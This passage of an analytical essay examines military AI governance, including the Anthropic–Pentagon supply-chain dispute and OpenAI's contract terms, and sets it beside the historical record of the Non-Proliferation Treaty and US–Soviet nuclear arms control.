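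On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any business with the company. The formal designation followed within days. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the transition so that troops would not lose it in the middle of a war. "Department of War" is the administration's name for the defence department.

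Two courts then reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also found that the statute, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", did not cover the company. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the second statute covers risks from "any person" and that the majority did not think it required malicious intent. The majority concluded that the designation was a response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its advocacy.

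The wider ban therefore remains blocked, but the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. In October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree.

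The two sides still describe the limits differently. According to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in a November television interview that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. His description is broader than the two restrictions in the court record and hard to reconcile with the operational planning that Amodei listed among Claude's military uses.

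The courts also emphasised different facts about Anthropic's power over its product. Lin found that the military usage policy was a contractual limit that the company could not enforce technically, since it could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor alter a model after delivery. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals judges relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. The two points are compatible, because a developer can build refusals into a model before delivery but has to trust the customer afterwards.

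OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic was blacklisted. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists a ban on directing autonomous weapons among the company's "red lines". The contract language it quotes is narrower, barring the model from independently directing such weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This clause therefore adds no restriction beyond those the government already places on itself. The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and permits some autonomous weapons after review by senior officials.

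OpenAI answers that its technical arrangements provide the remaining safeguards, because its models run only in the cloud, under its own safety software, and not on weapons. This would keep them out of a drone that has to fight without a radio link. But a model in a data centre might still be able to pick targets for a drone that has a link, and OpenAI relies on its monitoring and staff to prevent that. The company also says its contract refers to current laws and policies, so any later loosening would not apply. In the published text, the sentence on testing cites the directive by its 2023 date, but the sentence on human control has no date. Trump ordered a new version of the directive in June, so the missing date could matter.

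Without binding law, some companies set their own limits on military use, but these had little effect on how much AI the Pentagon used. Amodei said that, as far as he knew, Anthropic's two exceptions had not slowed adoption. When Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon broke down, the Pentagon signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI. Removing Claude from Maven took more than seven months, which gave Anthropic some leverage, but not enough to win the dispute. Similarly, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit in September 2025 over mass surveillance of Palestinians, but *The Guardian* reported that the unit had already moved its data elsewhere.

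The dispute does support the view that missing rules matter, however. An "any lawful use" clause makes the law the only limit on what an army may do with a model. If the United States accepted a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people, the clause would prohibit using models for those weapons in all of these contracts. Without such a rule, a supplier that wants this limit has to negotiate for it alone, while its competitors may not seek it. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such a law would also bind its competitors, and OpenAI would not have to negotiate those limits itself.

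### Can the record separate the two explanations?

Rivalry explains the timing and location of adoption better than the lack of binding rules does. Ukraine's use of drones and targeting software grew enormously between 2021 and 2023 because Russia invaded, while international law on autonomous weapons stayed the same. Ukraine's openness to a binding protocol also would not have predicted that it would become one of the heaviest users.

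Voluntary norms have had little visible effect on procurement. The United States announced Replicator six months after launching its Political Declaration. The two were compatible because the declaration does not limit what states may buy, so it is a poor test of whether a norm limiting how many systems states buy would work.

Arms embargoes offer a slightly better test. The UN embargoes on Libya and on Sudan's Darfur region bind every member state. But outside powers had an interest in who won, and without enforcement the embargoes did not stop them from sending drones and munitions to the fighters. The embargoes may still have reduced the flow of weapons or raised their price, but nobody can measure this without knowing what would have arrived otherwise.

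The landmine treaty comes closer to the example treaty advocates need, in which a state gives up a weapon it values because of a rule. Finland, which has a long border with Russia and had built its defence partly around mines, joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 2012 and destroyed about a million of them. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to withdraw, citing the Russian threat. The treaty limited Finland's arsenal for more than a decade, then failed when the danger grew. This record partly supports both explanations. It suggests that a rule on military AI might restrain states that feel fairly safe, but have less effect on those that expect to fight soon.

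No treaty stops an army from using weapons that find and attack people without supervision, but in most documented cases a person still picks or approves the target. The most likely reasons are practical, since recognition software makes mistakes and a drone that misidentifies a soldier may kill someone on its own side. If so, armies could show less restraint as the software improves, and a binding rule would matter more in a few years than it would have so far.

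The record is not enough to determine how much a treaty would have slowed adoption. It does show that war and fear of rivals are enough on their own to make states adopt military AI, and it contains no example of a state that did so mainly because no rule forbade it.

### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security, argued in the *Texas National Security Review* in 2021 that military AI did not meet the usual definition of an arms race. He reasoned that spending on it was too small a share of defence budgets, and that AI is a general technology that armies absorb gradually, much as they absorbed computers. He still thought competition could lead states to rush to deploy unsafe systems. Spending has grown considerably since, but at about 1% of the American defence budget it is still far from the build-ups the term usually describes.

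Growth alone would not prove an arms race. Rivals must also be reacting to each other, and whether they are varies between pairs of countries.

Russia and Ukraine are the clearest case. Each side's jamming pushed the other to develop drones that can finish an attack without a signal, or that trail a fibre-optic cable and cannot be jammed. Both sides then looked for ways to shoot these drones down. The reactions are specific and follow within months, and each side can see what it is responding to. But they are part of a war in progress, so they are weak evidence of how states behave in peacetime.

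The evidence is mixed on whether the United States and China are reacting to each other's military AI. When the Pentagon announced Replicator, it said the aim was to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people, which is mostly a reaction to China's conventional forces rather than its AI. Chinese military writers in the 2010s, however, closely studied the American plan to regain an advantage through robotics and AI. Beijing published its national AI plan in July 2017, three months after Washington set up Project Maven, the forerunner of today's Maven system, but that gap is too short for one to have caused the other.

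Leaders on both sides talk about AI as a contest for first place. This talk may become self-fulfilling if officials approve programmes because they believe a race is under way, although speeches are poor evidence of why a budget changed. The most direct sign of a race would be each country expanding its programmes after news of the other's, but nobody can check this because Chinese spending is secret.

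Most other states appear to be buying weapons that worked for someone else, as states ordinarily do, so "arms race" is the wrong description of their purchases.

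## Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons

Researchers can compare states that accepted a treaty on nuclear weapons with states that refused one, which they cannot do for military AI. Most states have belonged to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) for decades, while a few stayed out. The comparison is useful mainly for studying the spread of nuclear weapons to new states, because separate agreements covered the American and Soviet arsenals.

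Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly since the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, which at first sight suggests that the treaty worked. From 1945 to 1969, six states acquired them (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and Israel), or about one every four years. Since 1970, only India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have done so, or about one every fourteen years, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. In 1963, when four did, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*

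But Kennedy was giving a warning, and his number may have been too high. The spread might also have slowed without a treaty, once the states that most wanted the bomb had built it.

### The bargain and the inspectors

The NPT gives its members unequal rights. The five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons for now, but they must not help others get them and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and keep the right to civilian nuclear technology. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* cites Argentina's complaint that this was "the disarmament of the disarmed".

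The treaty now has 191 parties. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

Each member of the treaty without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The country declares its nuclear material and the plants that handle it, and inspectors check those declarations by counting and weighing items, taking samples, sealing containers and reviewing camera footage. They aim to notice quickly if enough material for a bomb goes missing. The agency puts that amount at 25 kilograms for weapons-grade uranium.

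This method depends on the fact that a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either in quantity takes specialised plants. A state that cannot divert material from its declared plants has to build secret ones, and until the 1990s inspectors hardly looked for those.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors visited its declared sites every year. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a large weapons programme that these visits had almost entirely missed (Congressional Research Service, 2017). Some of the secret work took place in buildings next to the ones they inspected, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*.

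CSIS reports that Iraq had about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium and might have been less than a year from its first nuclear test. Much of that uranium was research-reactor fuel that the IAEA had already recorded. The agency's inspectors had missed Iraq's plan to turn the fuel into a bomb and its secret efforts to enrich more uranium.

The inspectors had mostly checked whether Iraq's declarations were correct, without checking whether they were complete. The IAEA later acknowledged that it also needed to look for undeclared material. Its board confirmed this duty between 1991 and 1993, but the agency still lacked some of the legal powers to carry it out. In 1997 the board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to provide those powers. States that accept the protocol must report more of their nuclear activity, including uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts.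 They must also let inspectors into other locations at short notice, where a swab from a wall can pick up particles of uranium.

The Additional Protocol is voluntary, but it binds the states that bring it into force. By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with a safeguards agreement had done so, according to the IAEA. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's summary of the IAEA's conclusions for 2024 lists 137 states with both the protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Inspectors had finished assessing 75 of them and found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity, but were still assessing another 61. In states with only the comprehensive agreement, inspectors could vouch for declared material at most.

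Syria had not brought the protocol into force when Israel bombed a suspected reactor there in 2007. The IAEA had largely missed it.

### Caught, but not stopped

North Korea is a different sort of failure, because inspectors noticed the cheating early. The country joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. Their samples did not match its account of how much plutonium it had produced. When the inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium programme, but the deal collapsed. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

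The NPT has no means of forcing a member to stop developing nuclear weapons. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, whose permanent members can veto a response, and any other response is up to individual governments. North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty at least alerted other governments that it was probably building nuclear weapons, but it still acquired them.

In Iran, an exiled opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and inspectors uncovered much of the rest of the programme over the following years. In 2019 and 2020, they used the wider access modelled on the Additional Protocol to visit three places that Iran had never declared, and they found man-made uranium particles at each, as the IAEA told its board in 2025. Iraq had been able to keep inspectors out of the building next door to the one they were inspecting, but this wider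 access prevented Iran from doing the same.

The dispute continued after the particles were found. In June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and the next day Israel began bombing Iran. The United States joined the bombing within ten days. By November inspectors had returned to many of the sites the attacks had spared, though IAEA (2025) reported that they had not regained full access. Earlier Security Council resolutions against Iran were also back in effect, according to *U.S. Statement* (2025). A second war began in February 2026.

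Other governments could draw opposite lessons from Iran's experience. Iran stayed in the treaty and its enemies bombed it, while North Korea left, built weapons and has not been attacked since. Some governments might conclude that a state that wants to be safe should finish its bomb before anyone can stop it. But Iran had spent two decades under suspicion, and its programme brought sanctions and two wars without producing a weapon. Most governments would not want to take that risk. It is too early to know which lesson will persuade more of them.

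### The exporters' club

India was never a party to the NPT, so it did not violate the treaty when it exploded a nuclear device in 1974. It had made the plutonium in a reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water from the United States. Both countries had believed that India would use their help peacefully.

The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes the gap that India's 1974 nuclear test exposed. The NPT required safeguards on exported material and equipment, but it did not cover know-how, and nothing in it discouraged suppliers from selling the technology to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. France, a major exporter, had refused to join the treaty, so French companies could take the business if other suppliers tightened their terms.

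US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger arranged confidential talks among seven suppliers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. The French feared joining what would look like a cartel of nuclear "haves". Kissinger persuaded them to join by promising that the group would decide by consensus, but this requirement kept its early rules weak. The group's guidelines, approved in 1975, called for restraint in selling sensitive technology and listed items that suppliers should export only under safeguards.

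This club became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and the group stopped meeting in 1978 because its members disagreed about what to do next. After the discoveries in Iraq, they began meeting again and agreed to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities. In 2008 they exempted India from this requirement, even though India's nuclear test had led them to form the group.

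The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 participating governments, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023). Reitmann (2025), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, describes it as the multilateral export control regime with the most members.

Some of the credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low probably belongs to the suppliers' group rather than to binding law. Its member governments voluntarily controlled their exports and agreed not to undercut each other. But the group relied on IAEA safeguards to check what buyers did with their purchases. Its guidelines also could not prevent a country from developing the technology itself, as an American official conceded at the time.

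### Members that never wanted the bomb

Statistical studies disagree about whether the treaty slowed proliferation. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tabulated 13 earlier results. Six associated the treaty with less proliferation, and seven were mixed or showed no significant relationship. Such a tally settles little because the studies draw on much the same history. Few states have sought nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when some of their programmes began, so recoding two or three cases can change a result.

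CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* sets out a harder problem, which is that governments choose whether to join. A country with no interest in the bomb loses nothing by signing and may get reactor technology in return. If it then builds no bomb, the treaty has not changed its behaviour. Another country may have wanted weapons but signed under pressure from an ally, then been hindered by inspections. In a third, a new government may regret its predecessor's signature but fear that expelling the inspectors would reveal its intentions. All three appear in the data as members without nuclear weapons, and none has a reason to disclose any past interest in building them.

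Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to compare treaty members with similar non-members. Each observation was one country in one year, such as Brazil in 1985. They used the data on each country to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the treaty, then paired members with non-members that looked similar on this and other measures. They then compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. CSIS reports that they estimated a yearly probability of 6.65% for non-members, nearly six times the 1.14% for members.

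Suppose these rates stayed constant for ten years. The chance that a country would pursue the bomb at least once would then be

1 − (1 − 0.0665)¹⁰ ≈ 50% outside the treaty, and

1 − (1 − 0.0114)¹⁰ ≈ 11% inside.

This calculation shows how quickly a modest yearly difference can add up, but it is a poor forecast. It treats each year as an independent decision, whereas a government that wants the bomb this year will usually want it next year too. The rates are averages over past decades in which alliances, technology and treaty membership all changed. The 50% figure applies to almost no country today, because few remain outside the treaty and most of those already have nuclear weapons. The calculation also covers the pursuit of a bomb, which is much easier than getting one.

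Matching also accounts only for differences that researchers can observe. Suppose the treaty had no effect and countries differed only in a hidden desire for the bomb, with those that had the desire pursuing it at a rate of 10% a year and the rest at 0.5%. To produce the estimates above, about 65% of the matched observations outside the treaty would have to come from countries with the hidden desire, against about 7% of those inside. That would be a very large difference to remain after matching, which is consistent with the study's tests indicating that only a large hidden factor would overturn its result.

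A large hidden difference is still possible. Refusing to sign was a sign that a government wanted to keep its options open, and India, Pakistan and South Africa all stayed outside the treaty while they worked on weapons. The bias could instead make the NPT look less effective than it was. If the United States pressed hardest on the countries it found most suspicious, some of the governments that joined would have been reluctant members.

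The matched study is the best statistical evidence that the treaty reduced proliferation, but I put more weight on the direction of its result than on the sixfold size of the gap.

 

### Allies, sanctions and hard engineering

Several other things discouraged proliferation in the same decades. West Germany and Japan could have built nuclear weapons, but both relied on an American promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. A government with such a guarantee has less need for its own bomb and risks losing the guarantee by building one.

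American pressure curbed nuclear weapons work in South Korea and Taiwan where NPT membership had not. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s and continued it after ratifying the treaty in 1975. It gave up its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium only after the United States called its wider relationship with South Korea into question. Taiwan, a member since 1970, kept returning to weapons research until the United States made it shut down a reactor in 1988.

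Sanctions may have prevented more nuclear programmes than their record suggests. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that the threat of American sanctions works best on governments that depend on the United States, and that most of these governments never start a programme. The governments that do start one have little to lose from sanctions, so sanctions look ineffective against them. This is also a selection problem, but one that hides successes. The policy depends on American politics as well. ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, published a review of Miller's later book that stresses the role of Congress and asks whether the policy can survive partisan polarisation.

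The Soviet Union also wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. According to CSIS, China's 1964 test surprised both superpowers and pushed them to work together on the treaty. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman model the NPT as collusion between the superpowers, with each holding back its own allies. Their model explains much about the Cold War but less about what followed, when France and China joined in 1992 and the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

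Building a bomb is also difficult. Libya bought centrifuge equipment on the black market, got little use from it and gave up its programme in 2003. But dozens of states have the money and engineers to build one, so difficulty cannot explain why Germany and Japan have not.

Researchers cannot simply divide the credit among these causes, such as the treaty and American pressure, because the effect of some depends on others. As a hypothetical example, suppose the treaty's inspections raise the chance of discovering a secret programme from 20% to 60%, and foreign governments stop half the programmes they discover. Inspections then raise the share of programmes stopped from 10% to 30%, a gain of 20 percentage points. The same inspections would add nothing if governments never acted on a discovery, and 40 points if they stopped every programme they found.

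CSIS concludes that the treaty at least made proliferation harder to do and easier to stop. The cases support that conclusion, but they don't show how many more states would have acquired nuclear weapons without the treaty.

### After three failed conferences

The NPT's parties meet every five years to review it. Their latest conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace the deadlock largely to one sentence, under which Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded plants. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and never put the text forward.

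Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament. They had worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. A reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons also disappeared during the negotiations, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

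In October a General Assembly committee adopted a Japanese-led resolution that noted the failure and called on the nuclear powers to meet their disarmament obligations. Jiji Press (2026) reported 150 votes in favour, with China and Russia against and the United States and France abstaining.

Members remain bound by the treaty when a conference fails. Experts have been predicting the treaty's collapse since India's nuclear test in 1974, after which the CIA thought ten more countries might develop nuclear weapons, according to the history site Bunk. Conferences also ended without agreement in 1980, 1990 and 2005, and no wave of new nuclear states followed. The outcomes of the conferences seem to reflect how angry members are more than whether they comply.

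A member that started a weapons programme or gave notice to leave would be a more serious warning. *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) presents statistical evidence that states are more likely to comply when fewer others have cheated. If that is right, a single Iranian or South Korean bomb could damage the treaty more than another failure to agree on a document, because it would change what other governments expect of their neighbours.

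### What carries over to AI

The NPT was helped by the difficulty of making nuclear material for weapons, a bottleneck that most military AI lacks. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and enriching it takes large or specialised plants. Drones can run on cheap computers and software that anybody can copy. Chips for training the largest models are a closer match because few companies make them, so the Nuclear Suppliers Group may be a better precedent for controlling them than the treaty. But the exporters agreed only after a shock, India's nuclear test, and their agreement had to include France.

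The great powers' interests in an AI treaty are also different. The United States and the Soviet Union could enforce the NPT against others while keeping their own weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons with the same rules for everyone would require the United States, Russia and China to limit themselves. An AI treaty modeled on the NPT would let the leading military powers keep certain systems and stop everyone else from getting them. Washington and Moscow might prefer that to the drafts in Geneva, but many of the governments now asking for a treaty have complained about the NPT's unequal rules for half a century.

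The nuclear record therefore gives some support to the idea that a binding rule can slow the spread of a weapon to new states, provided that powerful governments want to enforce it. It gives much less reason to think that a rule would slow a race between those governments. Nearly every state without nuclear weapons already has a binding obligation not to acquire them, so the lack of a rule on AI could affect their spread only if AI helped a state evade that obligation.

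## What treaties did to the American and Soviet nuclear race

The American and Soviet governments negotiated limits on their nuclear arsenals with each other, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty set no ceiling on them. The last of these limits lapsed in February 2026. The agreements are the longest record of how binding rules affect two hostile states that both want a weapon. A sceptic could argue that they only formalised decisions the two sides had already made.

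| Year | Event | American warheads | Soviet or Russian warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Baruch Plan | 9 | 0 |
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban | 28,000 | 4,200 |
| 1972 | First limits on launchers and missile defences | 26,500 | 14,500 |
| 1986 | Soviet peak | 23,300 | 40,000 |
| 1991 | START I signed | 19,000 | roughly 30,000 |
| January 2026 | Eve of New START's expiry | 3,700 | 4,400 |

The rows up to 1991 use rounded estimates from the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group. The Soviet numbers are much less certain than the American ones. The last row comes from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). All the figures exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

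The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, before either side had accepted any limit on numbers. The Soviet stockpile nearly tripled in the fourteen years after the first limit. Treaties alone therefore don't explain when the stockpiles grew or shrank.

### The offer of 1946

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and would license and inspect the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

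Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Controls would come later, and the veto would stay.

Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. The American plan would have opened Soviet territory to foreign managers while the United States still had the only bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up those bombs before anyone could check for a Soviet bomb program, which already existed. The commission endorsed the American approach that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

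The race would have been easiest to stop when only about nine bombs existed, but it was a bad time to propose stopping because the United States had all of them. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and was not going to accept a permanent American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

### Testing moves underground

The two governments accepted their first major limit after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought them close to nuclear war. In August 1963 they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

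The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to check them. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, and the United States wanted more inspections a year than the Soviet Union would allow. Each side could detect the prohibited tests from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

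After signing the treaty, both superpowers moved their testing underground. They carried out roughly two thirds of all their nuclear tests after that point, and American military chiefs had supported the treaty only on condition that underground testing continue vigorously. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which people in both countries feared, and made very large warheads harder to develop. It had no visible effect on the number of weapons, and the Soviet stockpile more than tripled in the next nine years.

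### How the launcher limits moved the race

In January 1967 President Lyndon Johnson wrote a secret letter to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that described the security dilemma more plainly than leaders usually do to a rival. *No Losers*, by George Perkovich, quotes the letter at length. Johnson said he was under pressure to build both missile defences and missiles that could get through any Soviet defences. He expected the Soviet Union to respond in kind, leaving both countries with "colossal costs" and little extra security.

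The talks that followed produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two missile-defence sites with 100 interceptors each, later cut to one site. A five-year interim agreement froze the number of launchers (silos and submarine tubes for long-range missiles) at about 1,710 for the United States and about 2,350 for the Soviet Union. The United States accepted the lower number because it was ahead in bombers and in missiles with several warheads, neither of which the agreement limited.

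Satellites made it possible to verify these limits. By the late 1960s each side could photograph the other's silos and submarine yards from orbit, and both agreements forbade interference with this monitoring. But satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile in its silo carried, so the negotiators capped launchers, which they could count, rather than warheads.

Both sides then put more warheads on each missile, using *multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles* (MIRVs), which let one missile hit several separate targets. By the late 1970s the American missile force looked approximately like this:

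| Missile | Launchers | Separate targets per missile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman II and Titan II | 504 | 1 | 504 |
| Minuteman III | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
| Polaris | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| Poseidon | 496 | about 10 | about 4,960 |
| All | 1,710 | | about 7,270 |

The United States had added no launchers, but its missiles could hit more than four times as many targets as the same number of single-warhead missiles. The Soviet Union followed in the middle of the decade. Its 308 largest missiles alone could eventually carry about 3,000 warheads.

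The United States began deploying MIRVs in 1970, before the launcher freeze, and said they were mainly meant to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The ABM Treaty removed most of that reason, but the programme went ahead. The freeze added another reason for MIRVs, because a military that can't build more silos can still put more warheads on each missile. Without the freeze, the two sides might have built more launchers as well as more warheads, so it may have limited the race somewhat, but it left warhead numbers, which were growing fastest, unrestricted.

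Domestic bargaining made this worse. Perkovich explains that American presidents usually win military and congressional support for a treaty by funding weapons it does not cover. Senator Stuart Symington complained in early 1972 that the administration was using the talks to "sandbag the Congress into heavy additional arms expenditures". The Obama administration made a similar trade in 2010, promising about $85 billion over ten years for nuclear weapons facilities while seeking Senate votes for New START.

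The case that the ABM Treaty restrained the two sides is stronger. Sceptics reply that Congress was unlikely to pay for more than two missile-defence sites anyway. That explains American restraint in the first few years, but not over the thirty that the treaty lasted. It also doesn't explain why the Soviet Union, after building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that the treaty prohibited, later corrected the violation, as Perkovich notes. Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations, was in power by then, but the radar would not have been a violation without the treaty.

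### Cuts, with inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further than any earlier agreement by eliminating all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Inspectors visited bases, watched the destruction and kept a permanent post outside a missile factory in each country.

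Some of these missiles were only a few years old, and Soviet planners had valued them. The treaty is therefore a clearer example of states giving up a weapon they wanted than the ban on blinding lasers is. But it had large gaps. It allowed missiles on ships and aircraft, and it let each side keep the nuclear material from the warheads.

The proposal to cut to zero was close to a bluff at first. According to Perkovich, the Pentagon official Richard Perle persuaded President Ronald Reagan to make it in 1981 partly because an administration that looked willing to negotiate could more easily get money for new weapons. Gorbachev unexpectedly accepted it six years later.

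The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in July 1991, limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers carrying no more than 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules. Both sides exchanged detailed data and accepted on-site inspections. This time the limits covered warheads, so neither side could respond by loading more onto each missile.

The sceptics' best evidence is that the American stockpile had fallen from about 21,000 weapons in 1990 to about 11,000 by the time START I entered into force in December 1994. Part of that fall followed pledges, made outside any treaty, by President George H. W. Bush in September 1991 and Gorbachev in October to withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and each government had many weapons it no longer saw a use for. The end of the Cold War probably caused most of the cuts.

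The treaties seem to have mattered more once relations worsened again. Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 Russia had deployed about 704 of the 928 warheads assigned to its submarine missiles. Some submarines were being refitted, but Kristensen and Korda think Russia had also put fewer warheads on its missiles to stay under New START's limit. Russia was then in the fourth year of its war against Ukraine, which the United States was arming. If the limit was all that kept those warheads in storage, it was restraining Russia even while relations with the United States were hostile.

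### Why they agreed when they did

The largest obstacle to an agreement in 1946 was that the United States was far ahead. The Soviet Union accepted a freeze on launchers only after it had caught up. Crises also helped, though the Cuban missile crisis led to a test ban and a hotline rather than a limit on the number of weapons. Contrary to Gray's paradox, the two governments were still enemies when they signed treaties in 1963 and 1972.

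In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Jane Vaynman argues that adversaries are also more likely to sign an agreement when domestic political upheaval makes them less sure about each other. Such upheaval includes changes of leader, cabinet reshuffles and mass protests. Even a new leader who is no friendlier can have this effect if the other side loses confidence in its old judgement.

The treaty game used earlier shows how doubt can help cooperation, though it usually makes cooperation harder. In that game, mutual restraint was worth one point more than mutual arming, and holding back while the other side cheated was worth one point less. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that inspections subtract 0.3 points and reduce the loss from a cheat from 1 point to 0.2.

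| Chance that the rival would cheat | Value of a deal without inspections | Value of a deal with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.80 | −0.38 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.58 |

A government that is 90% sure its rival would cheat wants no deal. If political upheaval in the rival state lowers that estimate to 50%, a deal with strict inspections becomes worth having, although the government still doesn't trust its rival. Vaynman calls this path *risking*. On the other path, *hedging*, states that had relied on an informal understanding become less sure of each other and put that understanding in writing, with light monitoring.

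The INF Treaty is her opening example of the first path. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate and how much verification to demand. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been studying the Iran-Contra scandal and the Republicans' losses in the 1986 midterm elections. The two countries signed the treaty three months after the Miami meeting and accepted more intrusive inspections than they ever had before.

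One could find some political upheaval before almost any treaty, so this story is weak evidence by itself. Vaynman also compiled a data set of about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, and she claims that volatility makes agreements more likely on average. Perkovich, by contrast, argues that American polarisation now makes any compromise with an adversary so politically damaging at home that few elected officials would support one. They can both be right, because upheaval may make a rival willing to negotiate with Washington while the Senate, where a treaty needs two thirds of the votes, remains unwilling to approve the result.

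### New START expires

New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) traces the treaty's decline. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the limits. In 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same.

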